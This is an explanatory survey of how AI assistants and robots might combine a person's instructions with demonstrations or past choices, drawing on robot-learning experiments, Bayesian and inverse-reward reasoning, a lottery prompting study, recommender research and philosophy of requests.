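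Adding a demonstration doesn't always help. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control a simulated robot in 340 trials per condition. The model succeeded in 22.9% of trials without a demonstration, 17.9% with one made of images and gripper positions, and 12.9% with one written as text. The model may already have identified the tasks correctly and failed because it couldn't move the robot precisely enough, in which case a demonstration would only have made the prompt longer.

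Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, did make the command and the demonstrations disagree. Their robot receives a command and up to 16 demonstrations, and its weights don't change. Each recorded demonstration is too long to use whole, so a program compresses it into eight short summaries. *ContextFlow* (2026) had done something similar with a single demonstration. Liang and colleagues trained their summaries to help predict the next key moment in the robot's own attempt. They also added a penalty when summaries from a different task, or from the same task done in a different way, predicted that moment just as well. For comparison, they trained a version whose summaries only had to help the robot copy movements.

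In one set of simulated tasks, the robot had to put two objects into a container. When the command didn't mention the order, the JEDI robot followed the order in the demonstrations 84.1% of the time and the comparison robot 52.2%, close to a coin toss. The researchers then used commands that stated the order and gave the robot eight demonstrations of the same or the opposite order. These are the shares of 80 trials in which it finished the task in the order the command stated, combining all the wordings they tried:

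| | Demonstrations agree | Demonstrations show the opposite order | No demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JEDI | 71.3% | 78.8% | 57.5% |
| Comparison version | 67.5% | 45.0% | not tested |

Contrary demonstrations made the comparison robot much less likely to do as it was told. They did not appear to harm JEDI's performance, and the small rise from 71.3% to 78.8% may be due to chance. Surprisingly, JEDI did much better with contrary demonstrations than with none. Those demonstrations showed the wrong order, but they probably still helped by showing how to grasp the objects and where to put them. The test used only two pairs of objects, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

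Training also affected how much the robot relied on its demonstrations. Liang and colleagues had deleted the command from half of the training examples. Without this step, the rate at which the robot pursued a goal shown only in a demonstration fell from 74.9% to 45.1%. Fang and colleagues had also tried deleting commands at random during training, but their robot had no demonstrations, so it relied even more on the picture and did worse on new commands.

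Liang and colleagues tested a real two-armed robot, using videos of human hands as demonstrations. In one task, the command was to handle a green object first, but eight videos showed the red one being handled first. JEDI followed the command in 8 of 10 trials, the comparison version in 5, and the robot without any demonstrations in 4. Across this task and another where the videos and the command disagreed about the destination, JEDI succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with one contrary video and 8 of 10 with eight. Ten trials are too few to establish an improvement, but there is no sign of the decline that Camassa and Shiller found in language models as the number of contrary turns grew. The videos contradicted the command on only one point and could still help with the rest of the task, whereas a reply of "EU" doesn't help a model that has to say "USA".

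## How would an ideal learner combine an instruction with examples?

To tell whether a chatbot or robot followed the right source, we need to know how much weight the instruction and the examples deserved. Probability theory has a standard answer, Bayes' rule. For each task the person might want, the learner calculates

P(task | instruction, examples) ∝ P(task) × P(instruction | task) × P(example 1 | task) × P(example 2 | task) × …

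and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. P(task) is the learner's prior, the probability of the task before any evidence. P(instruction | task) is the probability that someone who wanted that task would give this instruction, and each example has a similar factor. The instruction is therefore evidence about what the person wants, just as the examples are, and neither wins automatically.

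### An illustration

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a user is equally likely to want Russian or French, and users name the wrong language in 2% of their instructions. An instruction to translate into Russian then favors Russian by 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. Suppose also that each example shows the wrong language 20% of the time, so a French example favors French by 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. After *n* French examples, the odds on Russian are

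49 / 4ⁿ

Two examples lower the odds to 49 to 16, a probability of 0.75. A third lowers them to 49 to 64, a probability of 0.43, so French becomes the better guess.

This calculation assumes that the errors in the examples are independent. Suppose instead that the user pasted all the examples from one template, which is either right or wrong as a whole. The second and third examples then add nothing to the first. And if the French replies are the assistant's own earlier slips, equally likely whichever language the user wants, they are no evidence at all. These are the probabilities that the user wants Russian:

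| Origin of the French examples | 1 example | 2 examples | 3 examples | 10 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.43 | below 0.001 |
| One template | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The assistant's own slips | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Ten examples can be overwhelming evidence or none, depending on how reliable they are and whether their errors are independent. If 40% of the examples were wrong, each would favor French by only 1.5 to 1, and it would take ten independent ones to outweigh the same instruction. Experiments would have to measure how reliable people's instructions and examples are.

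A learner often can't tell which row of the table applies. Suppose it thinks the examples are equally likely to be independent or to come from one template. The probability of Russian then falls to 0.89 after three French examples but rises to 0.92 after ten. If the examples were independent and each had a 20% chance of being wrong, even a user who wanted French would produce ten French examples only 11% of the time, so a long run without exceptions suggests a template. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, by contrast, models generally followed the pattern more often as the run grew.

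The bottom row is the closest to their contrary turns. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) explains why an assistant shouldn't treat its own past actions as evidence of a person's goal. Otherwise, a robot that hasn't moved yet could conclude from its own inaction that the person doesn't need help. The paper's formula therefore includes the probability of the person's actions but not the robot's. An outside observer can use both the person's and the robot's actions, as in the earlier model from *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023).

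The user's silence about the French replies is still evidence, because staying silent is something the user did. If a user who wanted Russian would let half of the French replies pass without objecting, and a user who wanted French would let all of them pass, each silent turn favors French by 2 to 1. Six silent turns would be enough to make French the better guess. But the silent turns aren't independent either, since a user who isn't reading the replies will stay silent every time.

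### From behavior to reward

The illustration has two possible tasks and made-up error rates. A robot that has to work out how someone wants a cup carried faces endless possible tasks, so researchers describe a task by a reward function, which gives a score to each course of action. Inverse reinforcement learning infers this function from behavior. It usually assumes that people tend to choose better actions but don't always manage it:

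P(demonstration | reward) ∝ exp(β × reward of the demonstration)

The number β measures how reliable the person is. When β is zero, every demonstration is equally likely whatever the person wants, so the learner can't learn anything from the demonstrations. If a demonstration scores one point more than its only alternative, the person is four times as likely to choose it when β is 1.39, as in the illustration, and 49 times as likely when β is 3.89.

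Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same idea to goals that a person has written down. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt and not grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her function doesn't penalize it, and a robot that took the function literally might drive straight through. Inverse reward design treats the function as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes she chose it because it leads to good behavior in the places she had in mind:

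P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the resulting behavior in those places)

There was no lava in those places, so Alice could equally well have written this function if she hated lava. The robot remains unsure about lava and, if it plans cautiously, drives around it.

In one of their approximations, the robot works out how it would behave under the stated reward, then proceeds as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behavior. The more it trusts the designer, the larger β is. In the illustration, the instruction counted as much as about 2.8 examples, since 4 to the power of 2.8 is roughly 49.

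The instruction also carries this weight only for situations its author had in mind. A user who asked for Russian without thinking of the Paris office has said little about which language that office should get, so a few French examples from Paris could be enough to show that it should get French.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' mistakes is simple, since it assumes independent errors and no systematic bias. Cautious planning also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including things Alice would have liked, such as a giant pot of gold.

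### Words as choices

To combine an instruction with a demonstration, a learner needs to measure both on the same scale. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) does this by treating everything a person does as a choice from a set of options. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do. Likewise, someone who gives an instruction could have given a different one. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

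The learner translates each option into robot behavior and applies the formula with exp(β × reward). If the signals are independent once the reward is known, it then multiplies the results for all of them, using a separate β for each type of signal. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the same independence assumption to combine several stated rewards, each written for a different environment.

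Jeon and colleagues point out that a person's choice of signal is also informative. Someone who uses the off switch has chosen not to give a correction or an explanation. By the same reasoning, a user who adds an instruction to examples may have thought the examples weren't enough, which would be a reason to give the instruction more weight.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested a learner of this kind in simulated puzzles. In one, a person heading for one of four gems asks for a red key when there are three red keys. The learner gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both the person's words and movements, compared with 0.55 with only the words and 0.31 with only the movements. People who watched the same scenes averaged 0.67. The words and movements were each incomplete, so the test shows the value of combining them but not how the learner would handle a contradiction.

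A single sentence can also carry two kinds of evidence. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), a customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" picks a flight and also reveals that the airline matters. If that flight is expensive, a learner that looks only at the choice might conclude that the customer likes expensive flights. Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 such requests from people playing a booking game, then tested how often a learner could pick the customer's favorite from three new flights. It was right 52.8% of the time using only the requested flight, 57.8% using only the preferences implied by the wording, and 59.1% using both.

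Using both helped a little, and the pattern of the gain fits the point about independence. Customers kept mentioning the same few features, so their later requests often repeated what earlier ones had revealed. The flights they picked continued to provide new information about the other features.

An ideal learner would also consider which situations an instruction is meant to cover. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) had 99 people act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. The guides could give an instruction, such as which mushroom to take, or a description, such as how much a color was worth. They mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit only the patch in view, and descriptions when the tourist would go on to patches the guide couldn't see.

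Sumers and colleagues then used this advice to test several learners, scoring them on the average value of the mushrooms they would pick in other patches. A learner that took the advice literally scored 0.79. Two that assumed the guide always thought a fixed distance ahead scored 0.83 and 0.91. The best learner inferred both how far ahead the guide was thinking and what the guide valued, and it scored 0.94. A learner like this can resolve some apparent conflicts between instructions and examples. For instance, if "take the spotted red one" was advice about a single patch, a guide who picks a green mushroom in another patch hasn't contradicted it.

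### Using each source to interpret the other

Two sources are most useful together when they are ambiguous in different ways. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if each of two sources rules out some reward functions that the other can't, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. It also notes that most kinds of data from the same environment seem to have similar ambiguities.

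Instructions and demonstrations are often ambiguous in different ways. In an example from *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a person guides a robot arm carrying a coffee mug along a curve and says "Stay away." The curve could mean that the person wants the mug far from a laptop, close to a human, or just moved in curves. The instruction leaves out what to stay away from, but together with the curve it suggests that the person wants the mug kept away from the laptop.

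Masked IRL first gives a language model (GPT-5 in the experiments) the command, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's endpoints. The model has to explain why the person departed from that path, and it rewrites the command as "Stay away from the laptop." A second model, GPT-4o, then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for that command. During training, Masked IRL randomly changes the other numbers and penalizes the reward function if its score changes, which discourages the function from relying on accidental features of the demonstrations.

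The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier one that simply gave the reward function the command as an extra input. Its rewritten commands were right 76.4% of the time. The penalty also worked better than deleting the numbers GPT-4o marked as irrelevant, because GPT-4o sometimes marked the wrong ones and a deleted number can't be recovered.

This method helps more with vague commands than with wrong ones. If a person says "Stay close to the laptop" while steering the mug away from it, the laptop's position matters whether the mug should be near or far, so the method would mark the same things as relevant in both cases. It doesn't estimate whether the words or the movement are more likely to be the mistake.

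Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, do give the two sources explicit weights. Their learner adjusts a simulated car when the driver turns the wheel and speaks. Steering away from a traffic cone may take the car into a puddle, and the movement alone might suggest that the driver likes puddles. A language model reads what the driver said, picks out the relevant features, proposes a change to the reward for each and rates how precisely the words specify it. The change the learner actually makes is

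change = (*v* × correction + words) / (Λ*v* + 1)

Here "correction" is the change in a feature's reward suggested by the steering, and "words" is the change suggested by the language model. The number *v* is large when the driver's words are vague, and Λ is large for features the driver doesn't seem to be talking about, which keeps their rewards nearly fixed. If Λ is 1, "correction" is +2 and "words" is −1, the reward falls by 0.7 when the driver's words are precise (*v* = 0.1) and rises by 1.7 when they are vague (*v* = 10).

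In a test with 15 ordinary drivers, the learner that combined steering and words learned the intended behavior with less error than versions that updated from only one of them. But a learner that weights instructions by their precision would follow a precise instruction even when it is wrong, such as when a user types "Russian" but means "French".

A learner can also judge demonstrations by how consistent they are. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, assume that people care about the features that stay nearly constant across their demonstrations. Features that vary widely may be ones the demonstrations don't specify properly, so the robot explains in words what it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address it. The robot inferred better rewards this way than by asking at random. But consistency can mislead when the demonstrations share a source.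 If a person recorded every demonstration with the laptop in the same corner, the mug's distance from the laptop might hardly vary even if the person didn't care about that distance.

### When one of the sources is wrong

All these learners depend on a model of how people speak and act. Jeon and colleagues warn that if this model is wrong, a robot may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies what to do when two sources conflict because the learner's model of at least one of them is wrong.

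In one example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A program that learns from her words infers with high confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices infers with equally high confidence that she prefers cake. The first may have overlooked her wish to impress her friends, and the second may have overlooked that she gives in to temptation. At least one program is wrong despite its high confidence, and the learner can't tell which.

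Multiplying the evidence can go badly here. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Alice might also want pasta, and that all three foods are equally likely beforehand:

| What Alice wants | Probability of her words | Probability of her choices | Product | Final probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toast | 0.5 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 10% |
| Cake | 0.00002 | 0.5 | 0.00001 | 10% |
| Pasta | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.00008 | 80% |

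The learner is now fairly sure that Alice wants pasta, which neither source suggested. Pasta is the most probable because it explains both sources a little, while toast and cake each explain one well and the other almost not at all. This conclusion would be correct if the probabilities were right, but the two tiny ones come from models that assume Alice never shows off and is never tempted, and at least one of those assumptions is false. With more realistic probabilities, toast and cake would be well ahead of pasta. Building a perfect model of Alice is very hard, though, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted a method that tolerates an imperfect one.

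Multiplying the likelihoods from the two sources can also fail in a subtler way. Suppose the learner treats each source as the true reward plus bell-shaped noise of the same fixed size. Its best guess is then halfway between the two sources, and it is equally confident whether they nearly agree or are far apart, even though a large disagreement is a sign that something is wrong.

Their alternative doesn't try to decide who is right, and keeps a range of possible rewards open. They call it Multitask Inverse Reward Design, or MIRD. It starts with two reward functions, one from each source, and produces one possible reward at a time:

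1. It picks a random share between 0 and 1, for example 0.3.
2. It simulates a set of behavior in which 30% comes from an agent pursuing the first reward and 70% from an agent pursuing the second.
3. It runs inverse reinforcement learning on the whole set, as if a single person with a single goal had produced it.

Repeating these steps with different shares gives a collection of rewards. Each leads to behavior that is, on average, a mixture of what the two original rewards would produce. If both originals lead a robot to use soap when it washes dishes, so does every reward in the collection, and the robot doesn't have to ask about soap. Following any reward in the collection is also guaranteed to serve what Alice truly wants at least as well as following the worse of the two originals.

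The researchers tried this in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can use flour to make pasta or dough, and dough to make cake or toast, but it can't undo any step. They combined MIRD with a planner that avoids closing off options. When one source favored cake and the other toast, the agent usually made dough, which both need, and then stopped. A real assistant could ask Alice at that point. Simply adding the two rewards made the agent choose toast every time, because the toast reward was larger. MIRD was much less sensitive to such differences in scale.

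A second test shows a drawback of the method. This time, one source strongly favored cake, the other strongly favored toast, and both mildly favored pasta. MIRD made dough again, using up flour that pasta would have needed. That is the right choice if one source is entirely correct. But if both are wrong about their favorite dish, Alice may want pasta, and the agent should have saved the flour.

A variant called MIRD-IF allows for this by also considering rewards that take each feature's value from either source. The agent using it saved the flour but made nothing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between being informative and being robust to errors. An agent that allows for more possible errors keeps more options open and gets less done. The number of combinations also doubles with every feature on which the sources disagree, so 20 such features give over a million.

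Even basic MIRD sometimes did nothing when it should have made dough. When both sources make the same mistake, MIRD keeps it because it treats their agreement as information. This is the template problem again, this time with two sources that aren't independent.

MIRD normally gives the two sources equal shares on average. In the translation illustration, where the instruction was wrong only 2% of the time, this would ignore useful knowledge about which source to trust. The method therefore makes most sense when nobody has good estimates of how reliable the sources are. It is also slow because every reward in the collection needs its own run of inverse reinforcement learning, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues thought could require too much computation to be practical in realistic environments.

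## Do people convey what they want better by telling or by showing?

A learner can use Bayes' rule to weigh an instruction against examples only if it has some idea how reliable each one is. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) measured this for one kind of decision. They had people describe their preferences to an AI agent and also demonstrate them through choices, then checked which better predicted what the same people chose next.

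### Thirteen choices or one prompt

The 267 American adults in the experiment first chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, such as a certain prize or an 80% chance of a larger one. Each then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute on this step and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Finally, they chose for themselves from 13 new but similar pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to judge the agents.

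Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's new choices from the earlier choices alone and from the prompt alone. Its predictions could determine the person's bonus, so people had a reason to write useful prompts. Ellis and Huang also tried giving it other information:

| What Claude received | New choices predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's choices in easy pairs | 68% |
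| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude had written from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over prompts is statistically significant and larger than it looks, because Claude was already right 65% of the time without knowing anything about the person. Many people prefer the same lotteries. Choices added nine points to that baseline, and prompts added six. Two choices from harder pairs were enough to equal the prompt.

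A standard economic model, fitted to each person's attitude to risk and allowing for some random error, predicted 75% of the new choices, so Claude was using the earlier choices about as well as that model did.

Ellis and Huang think people's prompts did worse because people struggle to put their preferences into words. Claude's prompts support this, since they contained no information beyond the choices and worked nearly as well as the choices themselves. People's prompts averaged 239 characters, and Claude's averaged 1,546. People used words like "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude, while Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did.

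But Claude's prompts are summaries of what people chose, so they show only that the information can be put into words. People may not have been able to supply it without making the choices first. Writing such a summary isn't easy for a model either. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote led to 71% accuracy, no better than people's own. With Claude's prompts, GPT-5.4 reached 74%.

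Choices had the greatest advantage over prompts for people whose preferences reversed in ways that standard economic theory rules out. Someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair only divides both probabilities by four, which in theory should not change the preference. For people without such reversals, choices and prompts worked about equally well. Each additional reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 points with the prompt and 2.6 with the choices. A person who chooses this way has more to explain and may not have noticed the pattern.

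Choices gave better predictions than the prompt for 46% of people and worse ones for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang had also asked everyone which of the two the agent should use. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that predicted better, which is not significantly more than chance. However, the test had only 13 questions, so a single question moves a score by nearly eight points, and luck must have decided many of these comparisons. Some people who seemed to pick the worse source may have picked the one that would have predicted better over a longer test.

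### When the prompt and the choices disagreed

Claude's prediction from the prompt differed from its prediction from the choices in 25% of cases, and GPT-5.4's differed in 28%. Ellis and Huang then looked at what each model predicted from both sources together in the cases where its own two predictions had differed. Because there were only two lotteries to choose from, this prediction had to match one of the earlier ones. It matched the prediction from the prompt 67% of the time for Claude and 49% of the time for GPT-5.4.

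A description such as "I usually play it safe" could fit all 13 choices and still lead to a different prediction about a new pair, so not all of these cases are contradictions in the sense used for the translation prompt.

Claude's preference for the prompt was probably not the best policy. When two predictions about a two-way choice differ, exactly one is right. If the choices were right in a share *d* of Claude's disputed cases, the prompt was right in the other 1 − *d*, and these cases account for the whole difference in accuracy:

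25% × [*d* − (1 − *d*)] = 3%

This gives *d* = 56%, so the prompt was right about 44% of the time. Claude could still have done well if it followed the prompt mainly when the prompt was right.

Ellis and Huang suggest that Claude favors the prompt because Anthropic's training prioritizes a user's stated goals in a way that OpenAI's training on human feedback does not. This is doubtful, because the OpenAI method they cite was designed to make models follow instructions, and the two models differ in many other ways.

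### When words work better

The lottery experiment asked people to describe a tendency they may never have thought about. In teaching experiments, words work much better when the teacher has names for what matters. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) paired people up for an online game with eight kinds of object, each blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Collecting an object gained or lost a point. The learner collected the objects, but only the teacher could see their values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent the learner a message or replayed the round as a demonstration.

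In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, the researchers varied how complicated the rule was. In the simplest version, a single feature such as color determined an object's value. In harder versions, the value depended on a combination of features, so solid pink and hollow blue objects might be the good ones. At the end, learners gave the value of each kind of object. In the study's regression, their odds of getting a value right were about 1.2 times as high with messages as with demonstrations for the simplest rule, and about 3.6 times as high for the hardest.

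Learners who saw only demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the real one. If the teacher mostly collected triangles, for example, a learner might conclude that triangles were good and squares were bad. Teachers found demonstrating easy, because most just played the round as well as they could, but learners found it hard to work out the reasons behind the moves.

In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects were good but not their colors, shapes or fills. Their messages worked much worse, while demonstrations worked about as well as before. They had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", which was little help in the next round because the objects were in different places.

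People describing their taste in lotteries may be in a similar position. They can tell which option they like, but many don't have a term like "expected value" for how it differs from the other. If so, teaching them a few terms might improve their prompts as much as having an AI write the prompts, though Ellis and Huang didn't test this.

The precision of words can also lead people to leave things out. In an earlier experiment, *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers who used messages immediately named the most valuable objects, pink circles, but mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. Ellis and Huang describe a traveler who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book one with an extremely long layover, which the traveler would have ruled out if they had thought of it. The agent could have learned from a few past bookings that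 this person avoids long layovers.

### How far the lottery result generalizes

The choices in the lottery experiment were unusually informative because they were closer to deliberate demonstrations than to ordinary behavior. People knew that an AI agent would learn from their first 13 choices, and those choices affected their pay only through the agent's predictions.

People act differently when they mean to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, participants moved across a grid with colored tiles, and the learner was unsure which tiles were safe. Participants who were showing someone the task visited a greater variety of colored tiles than those who were simply doing it. They also retraced their steps an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10, apparently to signal which tiles were safe. An ordinary shopping history lacks such signals because the shopper isn't trying to teach anyone.

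The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, and two differed only in having prizes ten times as large. Past choices are less useful when something changes. Someone who has always traveled alone can tell an agent that they are now bringing a baby, which their earlier bookings would not reveal.

Most importantly, the experiment counts a prediction as correct if it matches what the person chose next. If people make the same mistake in both sets of lotteries, an agent that copies the mistake gets full credit. This is a fair test of prediction, but it doesn't establish whether choices should have more authority than words because they predict better. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences differ, for example because people give too much weight to immediate rewards or say what sounds respectable.

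### Choices that people would rather not make

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might reasonably conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

Their model applies this to websites that show one post or video after another. The user has a considered side, which wants to see some of the items, and an impulsive side, which keeps scrolling whenever an item is tempting enough. Suppose that an item is worth *v* on average while the user is still interested, and that spending the same time elsewhere would be worth *W*. After each item, the user stays interested with probability *q*. Each item also has a probability *p* of being so tempting that the user goes on to the next one regardless.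 Then, on average,

items viewed = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

benefit to the user = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first part covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers the scrolling after they lost interest. With invented values of *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, these are the results of two changes to a site:

| Version of the site | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
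| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Content stays interesting for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Content is harder to stop viewing | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |

The company sees the same increase from 10 items to 14 in both cases, so it can't tell from the length of a visit whether it has helped its users. If it makes the content even harder to stop viewing, visits get longer until *p* passes about 0.83. Beyond that point, a visit does the user more harm than good, and users who realize this stop coming.

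In the model, behavior is still some evidence of what users want. The considered side decides whether to visit a site, so quitting the site reveals something that long visits don't. Making a site somewhat more tempting can also leave users better off, if the more tempting items are worth more to them. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume from the start that the considered side represents what the user really wants, so their model can't be used to prove that it does.

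*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter, now called X. At the time, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes. Over about two weeks in February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

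Tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the latest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Users rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets among the latest ones, but across all topics they rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 higher. The study is therefore good evidence that engagement was a misleading guide to what users wanted from political tweets, but not that it was misleading in general.

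Milli and colleagues also ranked the roughly 20 tweets by the users' own answers. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties by whether a tweet contained such attacks, they greatly reduced hostility without giving users more tweets from their own side.

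The users in this study only had to say whether they wanted more tweets like the one in front of them, without describing their taste. This avoids much of the difficulty people had in writing prompts about lotteries. An assistant could similarly show someone a few of their past purchases and ask which ones they would want it to repeat.

### Adults who preach one thing and do another

The studies so far mostly test words and actions separately, but psychologists have also studied how children respond when an adult's words and actions disagree. In *Preaching and Practicing*, Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes (1967) had an adult teach children either a strict or a lenient standard for rewarding themselves, and also follow a strict or lenient standard in front of them. Children kept to the strict standard best when the adult both taught and followed it. Words and actions both had a strong influence,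 but words clearly had more.

Children who saw a self-indulgent adult were the most likely to break both the strict standard and the lenient one. If they had only been copying the adult's actions, they should have kept to the lenient standard. Seeing an adult ignore a rule may have made them less likely to follow rules in general. Experiments that record only whether the learner followed the words or the actions would miss this effect.

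Studies of generosity often found that actions mattered more than words. In Bryan and Walbek's 1970 experiments, an adult's own giving influenced how much children gave to charity, but talking about giving had no clear effect. *Raising Charitable Children* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that most later laboratory experiments confirmed the effect of example, while results for talk were more mixed.

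Some of the variation may come from what the adults said. Eisenberg and Geisheker's *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher* compared appeals to empathy, appeals to what people ought to do, and neutral remarks, and found that the appeals to empathy did make children more generous. Age may matter too. Psychologists at the University of Chicago found that at around age seven, children begin to use a person's moral statements to predict that person's behavior. A younger child may not see any conflict when someone says that stealing is bad and then steals.

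Outside the laboratory, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues found that talking to children about giving had a clearer effect than parents' own giving. They used American survey data from 2002 and 2007 to follow the same children over time and to compare siblings. They estimated that talking to a child about giving raised the probability that the child gave by at least 13 percentage points. Parents' own giving had no detectable effect, except among girls who were not African American. The estimate depends on assumptions about how parents respond to changes in their children, since parents might talk more about giving to a child who is becoming less generous.

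These children were learning how to behave rather than what the adult wanted for themselves, so the results apply only loosely to an AI assistant. The difference between laboratory and home may still be relevant. In the experiments, children watched adults give to charity, whereas parents may donate online or by mail, where their children never see it.

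## Should an overseer's words outrank their behaviour?

In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, people's past choices predicted their later ones slightly better than their prompts did. But a correct prediction of what someone will do isn't always a reason to help them do it. A dieter who tells a shopping assistant that they want to give up sugar, then orders dessert most evenings, will probably want dessert again tonight, and that may be why they told the assistant about their goal.

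Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things that an AI system could follow. For the dieter's assistant, they could lead to different shopping lists:

| What the system follows | What it does | What this could mean for the dieter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Buy nothing that contains sugar, perhaps not even fruit |
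| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Buy fruit but no sweets |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behavior suggests they prefer | Buy dessert |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if they were rational and informed | Depends on how they would weigh health against pleasure |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for the person | Buy healthier food, whatever they say |
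| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the person or their society sees it | Probably leave the choice to the dieter, within limits |

Gabriel favors the last option, partly because it can combine a person's own direction with limits on what the system may do. The dispute between words and behavior mostly concerns the first three. Hardly anyone defends the first as it stands. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, and Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that AI systems shouldn't be so literal. The best argument for putting words first is therefore an argument for following what the person meant by them.

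### An instruction as a decision

Suppose someone is writing a mediocre paper on a subject that doesn't interest you. You have no reason to read it until they ask you to. The philosopher David Enoch uses this example in *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011) to argue that a request can create a reason, an effect Enoch calls robust reason-giving. A review on the legal website Jotwell contrasts this with two weaker effects. A remark can draw attention to a reason someone already had, and a new fact can trigger a reason that depends on an existing one. For example, a price rise gives a shopper a reason to buy less because they already had to keep enough money for the rent.

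If instructions create reasons, a user who says "translate into Russian" has made a decision that was theirs to make, not just given a clue about which language they would enjoy. An assistant could correctly predict that they would be happier with French and still be wrong to write French. An ideal learner using Bayes' rule can't account for this, because it treats the instruction as evidence, which enough opposing evidence can always outweigh.

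In *What Makes Requests Normative?*, Weltman (2022) defends the view that requests are only evidence, but admits that almost nobody likes it. Weltman imagines a party host who announces that their wishes and requests will express equally strong desires. The host then requests the carrot on a guest's left and wishes aloud for the one on the right. The right-handed guest has time to pass only one. If requests had a force of their own, the guest should pass the carrot on the left, but Weltman thinks the guest should pass the one on the right, which is easier to reach.

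The example weakens the case for ranking words above behaviour less than it seems to. The host has told everyone in advance to give requests no special weight, so a defender of authority can say that the guests are doing as the host asked. People who instruct an AI system don't normally make such an announcement.

Weltman also accepts that a request can give consent in a way that knowing what someone would like does not, and this matters more in practice. Suppose you know that a friend wants to eat healthily and plans to ask you to step in if they order something unhealthy. They order a bucket of french fries before asking you, and you cancel it. Most people would find this objectionable, even though you were right about what your friend wanted. Weltman argues that this is because you lacked their consent.

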